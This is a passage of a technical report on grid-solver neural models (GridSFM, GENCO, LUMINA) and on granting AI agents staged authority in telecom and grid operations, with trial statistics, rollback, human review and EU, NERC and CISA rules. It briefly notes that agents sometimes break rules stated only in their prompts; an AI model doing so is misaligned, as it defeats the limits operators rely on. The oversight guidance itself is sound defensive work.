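The speedups were modest. On the South Carolina grid, predictions from the version tuned on 1,000 cases made Ipopt 1.55 times faster on average. Starting from the DC approximation made it 1.48 times faster, so the neural network added little. On the Texas grid, the predictions made Ipopt 1.12 times faster, which could be chance, and the DC approximation did slightly better at 1.17 times.

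Starting a solver from a bad guess can be slower than giving it no guess. When Ipopt started from the untuned model's predictions for the South Carolina grid, it took nearly four times as long as normal (0.26 times its normal speed).

These figures also exclude the time taken to make the prediction, which on the study's shared processor was typically 0.16 seconds for South Carolina and 1.3 seconds for Texas. Including it reduces the time saved on South Carolina from 38% to about 11% and makes Texas slightly slower than with no prediction. A GPU would remove most of this delay, since GridSFM needs about 0.04 seconds on one.

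Microsoft Research reports much larger gains for the September version, fine-tuned on 100 cases per grid. These are its average solve times in seconds, for ten problems on each grid:

| Buses | Ipopt alone | Ipopt from DC | Ipopt from GridSFM | GPU solver alone | GPU solver from GridSFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 61.3 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 6,470 | 56.4 | 146.1 | 59.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
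| 10,000 | 138.6 | 125.3 | 38.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Ipopt took about ten times as long to solve the Texas problems here as those in the independent study, so a good starting point could save more time. The model and fine-tuning method also differed. GridSFM gave Ipopt no advantage on the 6,470-bus grid.

The table also suggests that many utilities should try a faster solver first. On the 10,000-bus grid, switching from Ipopt to a GPU solver saved far more time than adding GridSFM to Ipopt. The GPU solver failed more often when it started without a prediction, but starting it from the DC approximation fixed that about as well as starting it from GridSFM's prediction.

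### Adding lines, stretching lines, raising load and changing grids

Fine-tuning prepares a model for one grid, but grids change. Jolotia and Pareek tested GENCO, LUMINA and GridSFM under five kinds of change and compared them with the DC approximation. The GENCO results in every row except the last are for a version fine-tuned on the 118-bus test grid.

| Change | GENCO | LUMINA | GridSFM |
|---|---|---|---|
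| Lines removed | Imbalance up to 5.5 times higher, still better than DC | Error in generator settings up to 3.5 times higher | Reactive violation below 10% of the generators' range |
| One line added | Imbalance up to 20 times higher, still better than DC | Error as large as DC's | Reactive violation up from 23% to 482% of the range |
| Key lines lengthened | Level with DC at about 5 times the length, over twice as bad at 10 times | 1.8 times DC's error at 6 times the length | Error no larger than DC's, but 30% of cases had no power-flow solution at 8 times the length |
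| Load raised to the grid's limit | Imbalance and voltage error 100 to 1,000 times higher | 16 times DC's error | Still better than DC |
| Unfamiliar grid | Worse than DC on every grid | 17 times DC's error on a grid similar to its training grids | Close to its usual accuracy on some, 10 times DC's error on the least similar |

The figures for added lines are from the hardest tests, where the new line carried 90% of its capacity. The test that makes lines ten times longer imitates wrong line data and weak long-distance connections, although no utility would actually lengthen its lines that much.

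GridSFM performed best overall. As load rose, its settings were more accurate than the DC approximation's, and conventional software could find a power-flow solution from them up to the grid's limit of 1.31 times the normal load. One reason is that GridSFM was trained on loads up to 1.20 times normal, while LUMINA's training on that grid stopped at 1.01 times, so LUMINA had to extrapolate much further. GridSFM also takes the lines' resistance and reactance as inputs. LUMINA doesn't, so its output stayed the same however long the lines became.

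Similarity to the training grids was a poor predictor of how well LUMINA performed on an unfamiliar grid. Jolotia and Pareek compared grids by five properties, including the numbers of buses and loops. LUMINA did badly on one unfamiliar grid even though the grid's five properties were all within the range of the training grids.

### Why training on outages doesn't cover additions

The simulated data used for these models includes grids with components removed but none with components added. A model that can handle a missing line may not be able to handle an extra one, because the two changes have opposite effects on the grid.

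Suppose two lines, each with a connection strength B of 10, join a pair of buses. The total is 20, and an outage of one line reduces it to 10. A model trained on both cases has a reasonable chance of handling a total of 15, which is in between. Adding a third identical line raises the total to 30, which is outside the range of the training data.

Jolotia and Pareek show that the same holds for a whole grid under the DC approximation, where no weighted average of the intact grid and its outages can equal the grid with a line added. Their argument also explains the trouble with longer lines. Stretching a line tenfold cuts its strength by 90%, so stretching 12 lines is like losing 10.8 of them at once. GENCO's training data for that grid had only one line out.

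A model doesn't always make large errors outside its training range. According to Jolotia and Pareek, GridSFM was trained without any missing lines and still performed fairly well when they removed some. But good results on outages may not carry over to new lines. A utility that plans to build lines could add them all to the simulated grid before generating the training data. The future grid would then be the starting point, and today's grid would be one of the outage cases, with all the planned lines out of service.

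### Why failures give no warning

A conventional solver reports a failure if it can't remove the imbalance, but a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always returns an answer. When Jolotia and Pareek raised the load to 10% above the limit, where no valid solution exists, GridSFM still returned generator settings. The power-flow calculation succeeded for 60% of these settings, but with generators far outside their reactive limits.

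GridSFM-Open has a separate output that is supposed to identify impossible cases. In the Texas and South Carolina study, the untuned model flagged all 500 South Carolina cases and none of the Texas ones. The versions tuned on 100 and 1,000 cases flagged nothing, not even 12 South Carolina cases that Ipopt couldn't solve. Microsoft reports near-perfect results for this output after fine-tuning on the 6,470-bus grid, so its reliability seems to vary a lot between grids.

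Calculating the imbalance is a better check because it needs only the prediction and the grid data, but it doesn't always show when predictions get worse. As Jolotia and Pareek lengthened the lines of the 118-bus grid, LUMINA's settings became steadily worse while its imbalance stayed at 136 MW. A utility that rejected any imbalance above 10 MW would have discarded all of these settings, but one that watched only for an increase would have missed the decline. The check also can't show whether a valid setting is needlessly expensive, because only a solver can find out whether a cheaper one exists.

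### Which uses the evidence supports

Fast screening is the most promising use. Puech and colleagues propose running GENCO on every outage and sending the suspicious cases to an exact solver. If the model is 29 times faster than the solver and flags 10% of cases, the whole run takes 1/29 + 0.10 = 13% of the time needed to run the solver on every case. If it flags 30%, the run takes 33%, so the time saved depends mostly on how many cases the model flags.

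The flagged cases should include any with a large imbalance, a broken limit or a line close to its limit. On a 2,000-bus Texas grid, GENCO's average error for slightly overloaded lines was 0.4 percentage points of their capacity, so rechecking every line predicted to be above 95% of capacity would catch most overloads. It would miss some, because individual errors can be much larger than the average, and Puech and colleagues found very large ones in every neural solver they tested. The exact solver should therefore check a random sample of the cases that looked safe. If it finds a dangerous one, the screening limits are too loose.

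Screening with a model only makes sense if the model has been adapted to the utility's own grid, and the utility has to repeat the tests whenever a line is added. The utility should also compare the model with screening by the DC approximation, which is even faster. GENCO's main advantage over the DC approximation is that it can find voltage problems.

Using a prediction as a solver's starting point is safer, because a bad prediction usually slows the solver but doesn't make its answer wrong. The utility can limit the delay by running the solver twice in parallel, once from the prediction and once from its usual starting point, and using whichever run finishes first.

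Using the predictions directly would require a repair step. Microsoft Research's repair step searches for the closest state that satisfies every equation and limit. On the 10,000-bus grid, it succeeded in all 100 test cases and took about 25 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for a full solve that started from GridSFM's prediction. The repaired settings cost 0.57% more than the optimum. For a grid that spends $1 million an hour on generation, that is an extra $5,700 an hour, which is a lot to pay to save 13 seconds. With the GPU solver, the repair was slower than the full solve.

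The repair also covers only the grid as described in the data. Before sending the settings to generators, software would still have to test them against the loss of each component under the N-1 rule. If any test failed, it would have to fall back on a conventional solution. Microsoft Research proves that the repair works reliably when the prediction is close enough to the best solution. But how close it must be depends on properties of that solution, which the utility doesn't know until it has solved the problem.

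## Deciding how much authority the evidence supports

The sensible way to decide how much authority to give a model is in stages, giving it more as the evidence improves and taking some back when the evidence gets worse. A solver can check a predicted grid state in seconds, and an agent may complete 600 sandbox runs without causing harm, but neither result settles what an operator should let the model do on a live network.

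Operators should grant authority for each task, not to the model as a whole. The same agent might reset hung router cards on its own, need approval to reroute traffic, and only advise on changes to the core network. Operators already work this way. NTT DOCOMO's agents only give advice, while Cassava's platform makes low-risk radio changes automatically and refers the rest to an engineer.

| Stage | What the model may do | Evidence needed to enter | What to monitor | What sends it back a stage |
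|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Diagnose recorded incidents | A pinned version that has passed the file checks | Wrong causes, harmful proposals, missed hand-overs | No better than the existing rules (back to training) |
| Shadow mode | Read live data and make proposals that nobody carries out | Beats the existing rules on a few hundred closed incidents | The same errors, plus delays and missing data | Clearly worse results than in replay |
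| Advice to staff | Show engineers a diagnosis and a suggested fix | Months in shadow mode, with no more errors than the staff make | Repair times, and bad advice that engineers followed | Slower repairs, or repeated bad advice that engineers follow |
| Action after approval | Carry out a fix once an engineer approves it | Successful repairs and rollbacks in a sandbox, and reviewers who catch planted errors | The result of every change, time spent per approval | A harmful change that reviewers approved, or a failed rollback |
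| Automatic action within fixed limits | Carry out listed fixes on a few sites at a time | Enough clean trials for the task, and tested limits, checks and rollback | Service at the affected and neighbouring sites, rollbacks, blocked actions | One serious harmful action, or more minor ones than the operator budgeted for |
| Wider automatic action | Act on more sites, or carry out more kinds of fix | Thousands of clean automatic actions, and separate evidence for each new kind of fix | Changes that interfere with each other, and whether staff can still do the work by hand | The same error at several sites, or a failed rollback |

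An operator should write down the triggers in the last column before a stage begins, because after the first bad repair, the people who built the agent can usually find a reason to treat the failure as an exception.

### What shadow mode adds to replay

In shadow mode, the model gets a copy of the live alarms, logs and counters through an account that can't change anything. Software records and timestamps each proposal but hides it from the engineers on shift, because seeing it could change what they do.

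Suppose a router card stops responding at 02:14 and twelve sites go silent. At 02:15 the model diagnoses a hung card and proposes resetting it. The engineer tries a reset at 02:25, but it fails, so she sends a technician, who finds burnt-out hardware. The model's proposal was harmless and reasonable, but its diagnosis was wrong, and the operator can't know that until the technician reports back.

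The technician's finding is a better standard for judging the model than the engineer's decision. A model scored on agreement with engineers can never appear better than they are, and it gets credit for sharing their mistakes. When nobody confirms the cause, a second engineer can diagnose the incident without seeing either answer, and that diagnosis can decide between them. The operator should also run its existing alarm rules on the same incidents, since a model that only matches those rules isn't worth the extra trouble.

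Replay overstates a model's performance in ways that shadow mode doesn't. A closed ticket may contain hints written after the repair, and whoever built the replay set probably dropped incidents with missing records. In shadow mode, the model has to work with live data, which arrives late and with gaps. But neither test can show what would have happened if the model's own fix had been applied.

Evidence also accumulates slowly for telecom faults. A network with ten router-card faults a week will have 130 in three months. That is enough to compare the model with the staff, and probably enough to start showing them its advice, but far from enough to justify automatic repairs.

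Evidence on grid models accumulates much faster, because the full calculation gives the right answer for every prediction. A utility that studies 9,000 possible outages every five minutes would collect about 2.6 million checked predictions a day. Most would be near-duplicates, though, because the grid usually changes little in five minutes. Even a full week of mild April weather amounts to a single test of mild conditions. The utility should therefore keep the model in shadow mode through a summer peak, a winter peak and a season of heavy maintenance.

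The connection that feeds data to the model also needs care because it could give attackers another way in. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA in the US, recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system so that the system needs no standing access to the equipment. This arrangement suits shadow mode, which doesn't require the model to send anything back.

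### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent takes n actions and none does harm. If its true rate of harmful actions is p, and the actions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the probability of a clean record over n trials to 5% and solving for the harm rate p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An agent with a higher rate would do harm at least once in more than 95% of tests of this length. A clean record therefore supports a harm rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

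For an agent that takes 200 actions a day, this gives:

| Clean trials | Rate still possible | Harmful actions a day at that rate | Time to collect the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 | 5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 15 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02 | 5 months |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.002 | 4 years |

A thousand clean trials are still compatible with about four harmful actions a week. Supporting a harm rate of at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one of the n trials produces a harmful action, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs about 47,000 trials to support the same rate.

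Good agents often fail this test. An agent that does harm once in 30,000 actions is three times better than a target of one in 10,000, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without doing harm. An agent ten times better than the target has a 74% chance. An operator that wants a reasonable chance of approving a suitable agent therefore needs to plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

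Bad agents can also pass if the team keeps retesting them. An agent with a harmful rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of a clean run of 1,000. If the team makes a small, useless adjustment after each failure and starts the count again, the chance of at least one clean run in twenty attempts is 64%. The test report should therefore list the failed runs as well as the clean one.

### Why related faults count for less

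The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but network faults often share a cause. A software bug in one make of router can produce 20 nearly identical incidents in a week. If the agent handles the first correctly, it will probably handle the other 19 correctly too, so they add little evidence.

A standard adjustment for grouped data estimates the number of independent trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

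where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 1,000 trials in groups of 20 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95. The rate that a clean record leaves open rises from 0.3% to 3.2%. If every group contains copies of a single incident, only 50 independent trials remain and the rate could be 6%. The adjustment is rough for rare events, and an operator will have to guess ρ, but even a guess is better than assuming that it is zero.

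Failures are also correlated. An agent that misreads a new alarm format will misread it at every site with that equipment. The operator may therefore see no harmful actions for a year and then 50 in an hour, rather than one every few days.

No adjustment can correct for conditions that the trials never included. If the operator collected all 30,000 trials before it upgraded its routers, the result applies to the old routers. Counting also can't rule out an accident like AT&T's outage of February 2024, because such events are too rare to appear in the trials and too different from one another for one to be good evidence about the next.

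### One accuracy threshold can't fit every task

Xiao and colleagues at ZTE, who created TeleCom-Bench, compare the models' scores for writing fixes with a "95% threshold required for autonomous deployment in production networks". They don't derive the figure or cite a source for it. At 200 actions a day, an agent that is right 95% of the time gets 10 wrong, and the harm depends on what those 10 actions do. Ten commands that the router rejects would waste a few minutes each, while ten restarts of healthy routers would seriously disrupt service.

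High accuracy can also hide the most important errors. If 20 of the 9,000 outages in a grid study are dangerous, a program that labels every outage safe will be 99.8% accurate but miss all 20.

An operator can set a better threshold by comparing how much an automatic action saves with how much damage a harmful one does. The figures below are invented, and the operator can replace them with its own.

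| Task | Saving per action | Cost of one harmful action | Break-even harm rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust one antenna | $20 | $400 | 5% | 60 |
| Reset a router card | $20 | $20,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Change the core network | $2,000 | $100 million | 0.002% | 150,000 |

A 95% threshold is about right for the antenna but 50 times too lenient for the router card. An operator might change its core network a few hundred times a year, so collecting 150,000 trials would take centuries. No realistic record could therefore justify letting a model make those changes unsupervised.

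Engineers also make harmful changes, so the break-even rate is added to theirs. If staff cause harm in 0.1% of card resets, the agent in this example could cause harm in up to 0.2% and the operator would still break even. Few operators seem to know their staff's rate, but they can estimate it from past tickets by counting how many repairs were followed within a day by a new fault on connected equipment.

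### Limits, independent checks and rollback

Since trials can't prove that serious harm is very rare, the operator has to make it hard for the agent to cause. The most useful limit is on how many sites one action can affect. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and 0.3% of them are harmful, it causes 0.6 site outages a day when each action can affect only one site, but could cause 300 a day when each action can affect 500.

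The limit also has to cover actions taken in sequence. An agent restricted to twelve sites at a time can still take down 2,400 in a day if it repeats a mistake 200 times. A simple remedy is to allow only one unverified change at a time for each type of equipment, and to wait until service counters show that it worked before starting the next. A 30-minute wait would slow the agent down, but AT&T's faulty change reached every customer in only three minutes. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because agents sometimes break rules that are only in their prompts.

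Each proposed change should also pass a check that doesn't depend on the model. If 1% of an agent's proposals are harmful and the check stops 90% of those, the share of proposals that are harmful and get through falls to 0.1%. The check can only help this much if it makes different mistakes from the agent. Cassava's separate validation agent, for example, is most useful if it looks at different evidence from the other agents, such as whether customers' traffic has recovered. A second copy of the same language model, given the same misleading log, will probably approve the first one's error. A good check for the router card is a script that blocks the reset if the card is carrying traffic, and a good check for a grid is the exact solver.

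Rollback is the last protection, and it needs testing too. Many routers can apply a new configuration provisionally and restore the old one unless somebody confirms the change within a few minutes. This works even when the change has cut the router off from the people trying to fix it. Other actions, such as a restart, can't be undone, so the agent needs stronger evidence before it takes them. The operator should practise rollback on real equipment during maintenance windows. By the 3/n rule, 60 successful rollbacks in a row support a failure rate below 5%. But restoring the old settings may not restore the service, as in AT&T's outage.

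Similarly, if an engineer uses a stop button to halt an agent halfway through a five-step change, the network may be worse off than if the change had been completed or never started. The button should therefore block new changes and either finish or reverse the current one.

Harmful actions are too rare to give early warning that an agent is getting worse. If the rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, an agent that takes 200 actions a day will still go five days on average before it does harm. Rollbacks, blocked proposals and repeated attempts happen more often, so they are more useful to watch. A rise in rollbacks from two a day to six would be obvious within a week. CISA recommends that operators log an AI system's inputs and outputs, and record its actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them apart from the staff's. It also recommends setting thresholds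 in advance for returning to non-AI systems.

### Retesting after a change

A trial count applies to only one combination of model, prompt, tools and network. Strictly, changing any of them resets the count to zero. Weekly updates like those AT&T planned for OTel 2.0 would therefore prevent an operator from collecting much evidence. At 200 actions a day, each version would complete 1,400 trials before it was replaced, too few to show that its failure rate was below about 0.2%.

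An operator that wants automatic action should freeze the model for months at a time, even though it will miss some improvements. When it updates, it can rerun the closed incidents and sandbox tests, then run the new version in shadow mode alongside the old one. If the two make the same proposals on thousands of live incidents, the old version's record is still fairly good evidence about the new one. The operator can review each case where they differ.

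Smaller changes need a smaller version of the same process. Adding a tool for restarting servers requires testing every task in which the agent might use it, not only the one it was meant for. When a new make of router is added, the agent should again need approval to act on routers of that make, but it can continue as before with the others.

The people who decide on retesting may never learn of some changes. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), a vendor's model update can alter how an AI tool behaves without changing the configuration records that US utilities have to keep, so the utility's change process may not detect it. An operator with its own copy of open weights avoids silent vendor updates, but it still has to treat a new weights file as a change. Recording the file's hash with the rest of the configuration is an easy way to do that.

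### When human approval catches errors

Requiring an engineer's approval is the most common safeguard for agents, and its value depends almost entirely on how carefully engineers review the proposed changes. Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes a day and 1% are harmful. If engineers catch 90% of the harmful changes, one gets through about every five days, compared with about one a day if they catch 45%.

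Research from other fields suggests that the lower figure is realistic when people rely on a system. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers watched gauges during a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to point out, while those without it responded to 97% of the same events. The task was close to that of an engineer in a NOC, so the result should concern anyone planning to filter alarms with a model.

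Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found something similar in 2023 when they asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right, and even the most experienced got only about 45%. Network engineers may do better because they can often test a diagnosis against live equipment, whereas a radiologist has only the image. There seems to be no comparable experiment in a NOC or a grid control room, and one would be well worth running.

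Whether engineers properly review an agent's proposed action or just click to approve it probably depends on what they see and when. An engineer who sees only "Reset card 3?" has no basis for disagreeing. If the screen also shows which sites the card serves, whether it is carrying traffic and what will happen if the reset fails, she can find a mistake in a minute. Asking her to name the likely cause before she sees the agent's answer should help even more, though it takes longer.

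Time is the main obstacle to careful review. At five minutes each, 200 approvals take nearly 17 hours, or about two engineers' full shifts. At 30 seconds each, they take under two hours, but the review is less thorough. Cassava's approval times are much shorter, but that could be because reviewers have better information or because they check less carefully.

High reliability makes it harder for reviewers to stay alert. If an agent is wrong once in 1,000 proposals, a reviewer who checks 50 a day will see an error only about once a month. An operator may then do better to let the agent handle routine changes within fixed limits and have engineers concentrate on unusual ones.

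An approval rate of 100% could mean that the agent is excellent or that reviewers aren't checking its proposals. To find out which, the operator can plant a few plausible but wrong proposals each week and have software block any that reviewers approve. If reviewers catch 45 out of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 79% and 96%. If they catch only 20, approval isn't providing much protection, and the operator should either change how it works or go back to using the agent only for advice. Reviewers should know about the practice, both because it's fair and because it will keep them more alert.

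Staff who rely on an agent for a long time can also become less able to take over from it. CISA warns that operators may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. A utility or telecom company that automates most card resets should therefore still have its engineers do some, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. CISA also warns that false alarms from AI systems add to operators' workload and distract them.

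### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on these questions, but it covers fewer telecom and grid models than one might expect. It puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or supplying electricity. National Law Review (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

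Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The definition also covers components whose failure would endanger them. For a system that qualifies, the Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops it, and the deployer, who uses it:

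- The provider has to state how accurate the system is, make it record events automatically, and design it so that people can override it or bring it to a halt in a safe state. The people who oversee it must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If using the system as instructed may pose a serious risk, the deployer has to suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities.

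The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, so an operator still has to work out its own threshold. The Act exempts testing done before a system goes into service, including replay and sandbox tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might include shadow mode on a live network.

It is still uncertain which systems qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the drafts closed in June 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system qualifies under the drafts only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical damage, or people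 from physical harm, and is used by an organisation that its government has designated as a "critical entity".

The European Commission's examples put most current uses outside the high-risk category. They exclude handling trouble tickets, optimising a telecom network, predicting its load and forecasting electricity demand. A router-card agent would probably be excluded too. One could argue otherwise, because an agent that cuts off emergency calls endangers people, and the Act's definition mentions failures that do so. But the Commission's examples suggest that it wants a more direct connection to physical harm.

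Grid operators may find it hard to tell which systems are high-risk. In McCann FitzGerald's grouping of the examples, a system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it monitors critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown procedures. But the Commission treats a system that warns the control centre of a likely outage as not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and the grid can operate safely without it. A model that screens outages before an exact solver runs could be classified either way. The argument for high-risk is much stronger if the utility stops running the full calculation on cases that look safe. Requiring an engineer's approval probably wouldn't change the classification, which depends on the system's purpose.

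Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. An operator that later retrains its model might lose this exemption, so it should take legal advice before relying on an early launch to avoid the duties.

### How the Act treats open weights

The Act's exemption for open-source developers doesn't cover high-risk systems, so a utility that builds a high-risk monitoring tool on a downloaded model has at least the same duties as one that buys a commercial product. It probably has more, because a company becomes the provider if it puts a system into service under its own name or gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. The utility would then have to document the system, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment,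 the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Part of that documentation may be hard to produce. The instructions for a high-risk system must describe the training data where appropriate, and AT&T has described most of OTel 2.0's training data only in outline. A fully documented release such as GENCO would make that description much easier to write.

The original developer may not have to help. Under the Act, if someone else turns a provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to share information and technical access unless it clearly stated that nobody should use the system that way. Microsoft Research's warning against using GridSFM in safety-critical settings looks like such a statement, although the rule covers complete AI systems and GridSFM is only a model. A separate rule requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in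 writing on the help they will give. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless the part is a general-purpose AI model. It is hard to see how such agreements would work for a model that anyone can download without registering.

### Binding rules for the North American grid

In North America, NERC writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, including the binding rules for control rooms. In the United States, these standards become mandatory when the energy regulator, FERC, approves them. NERC-certified operators make the real-time decisions and remain responsible for them even when a model provides advice. The requirement to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes also applies whatever software is used. A utility can therefore use a model to screen outages, but it must be able to show that the whole process still meets the standard.

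FERC (2026) approved 11 updated cybersecurity standards in March. The update lets utilities run more of their control systems on virtual machines, which could make it easier to test a model on a copy of the control-room software. The standards regulate system security and set no accuracy requirement for AI. One of them, CIP-010, requires utilities to keep a baseline of their configuration and control changes to it. In Ampyx Cyber's example, a vendor can update a model without changing this baseline. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is advisory.

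### Advice from CISA and NIST

The guidance from CISA and its partners isn't law either, but it goes further than the AI Act on how to introduce a model. It covers operational technology, systems that control physical equipment, so it applies more clearly to a grid control room than to a telecom NOC. It advises operators to test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live system. It also advises them to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

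CISA's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. It says predictive models are typically used in systems close to the equipment, and language models in office systems, often on exported data. This matches the evidence on grids fairly well, because a numerical model's output can be checked exactly before anyone acts on it, which is usually impossible for a language model's diagnosis. The advice still allows a language model to explain alarms to operators or draft a switching plan for them to check.

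CISA also refers operators to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The framework is voluntary and applies to any industry. Organisations that follow it identify an AI system's risks, measure them, manage them and make someone responsible for doing so. An operator can use it to decide who signs off each move to a new stage, but it doesn't specify how many clean trials that person should ask for.
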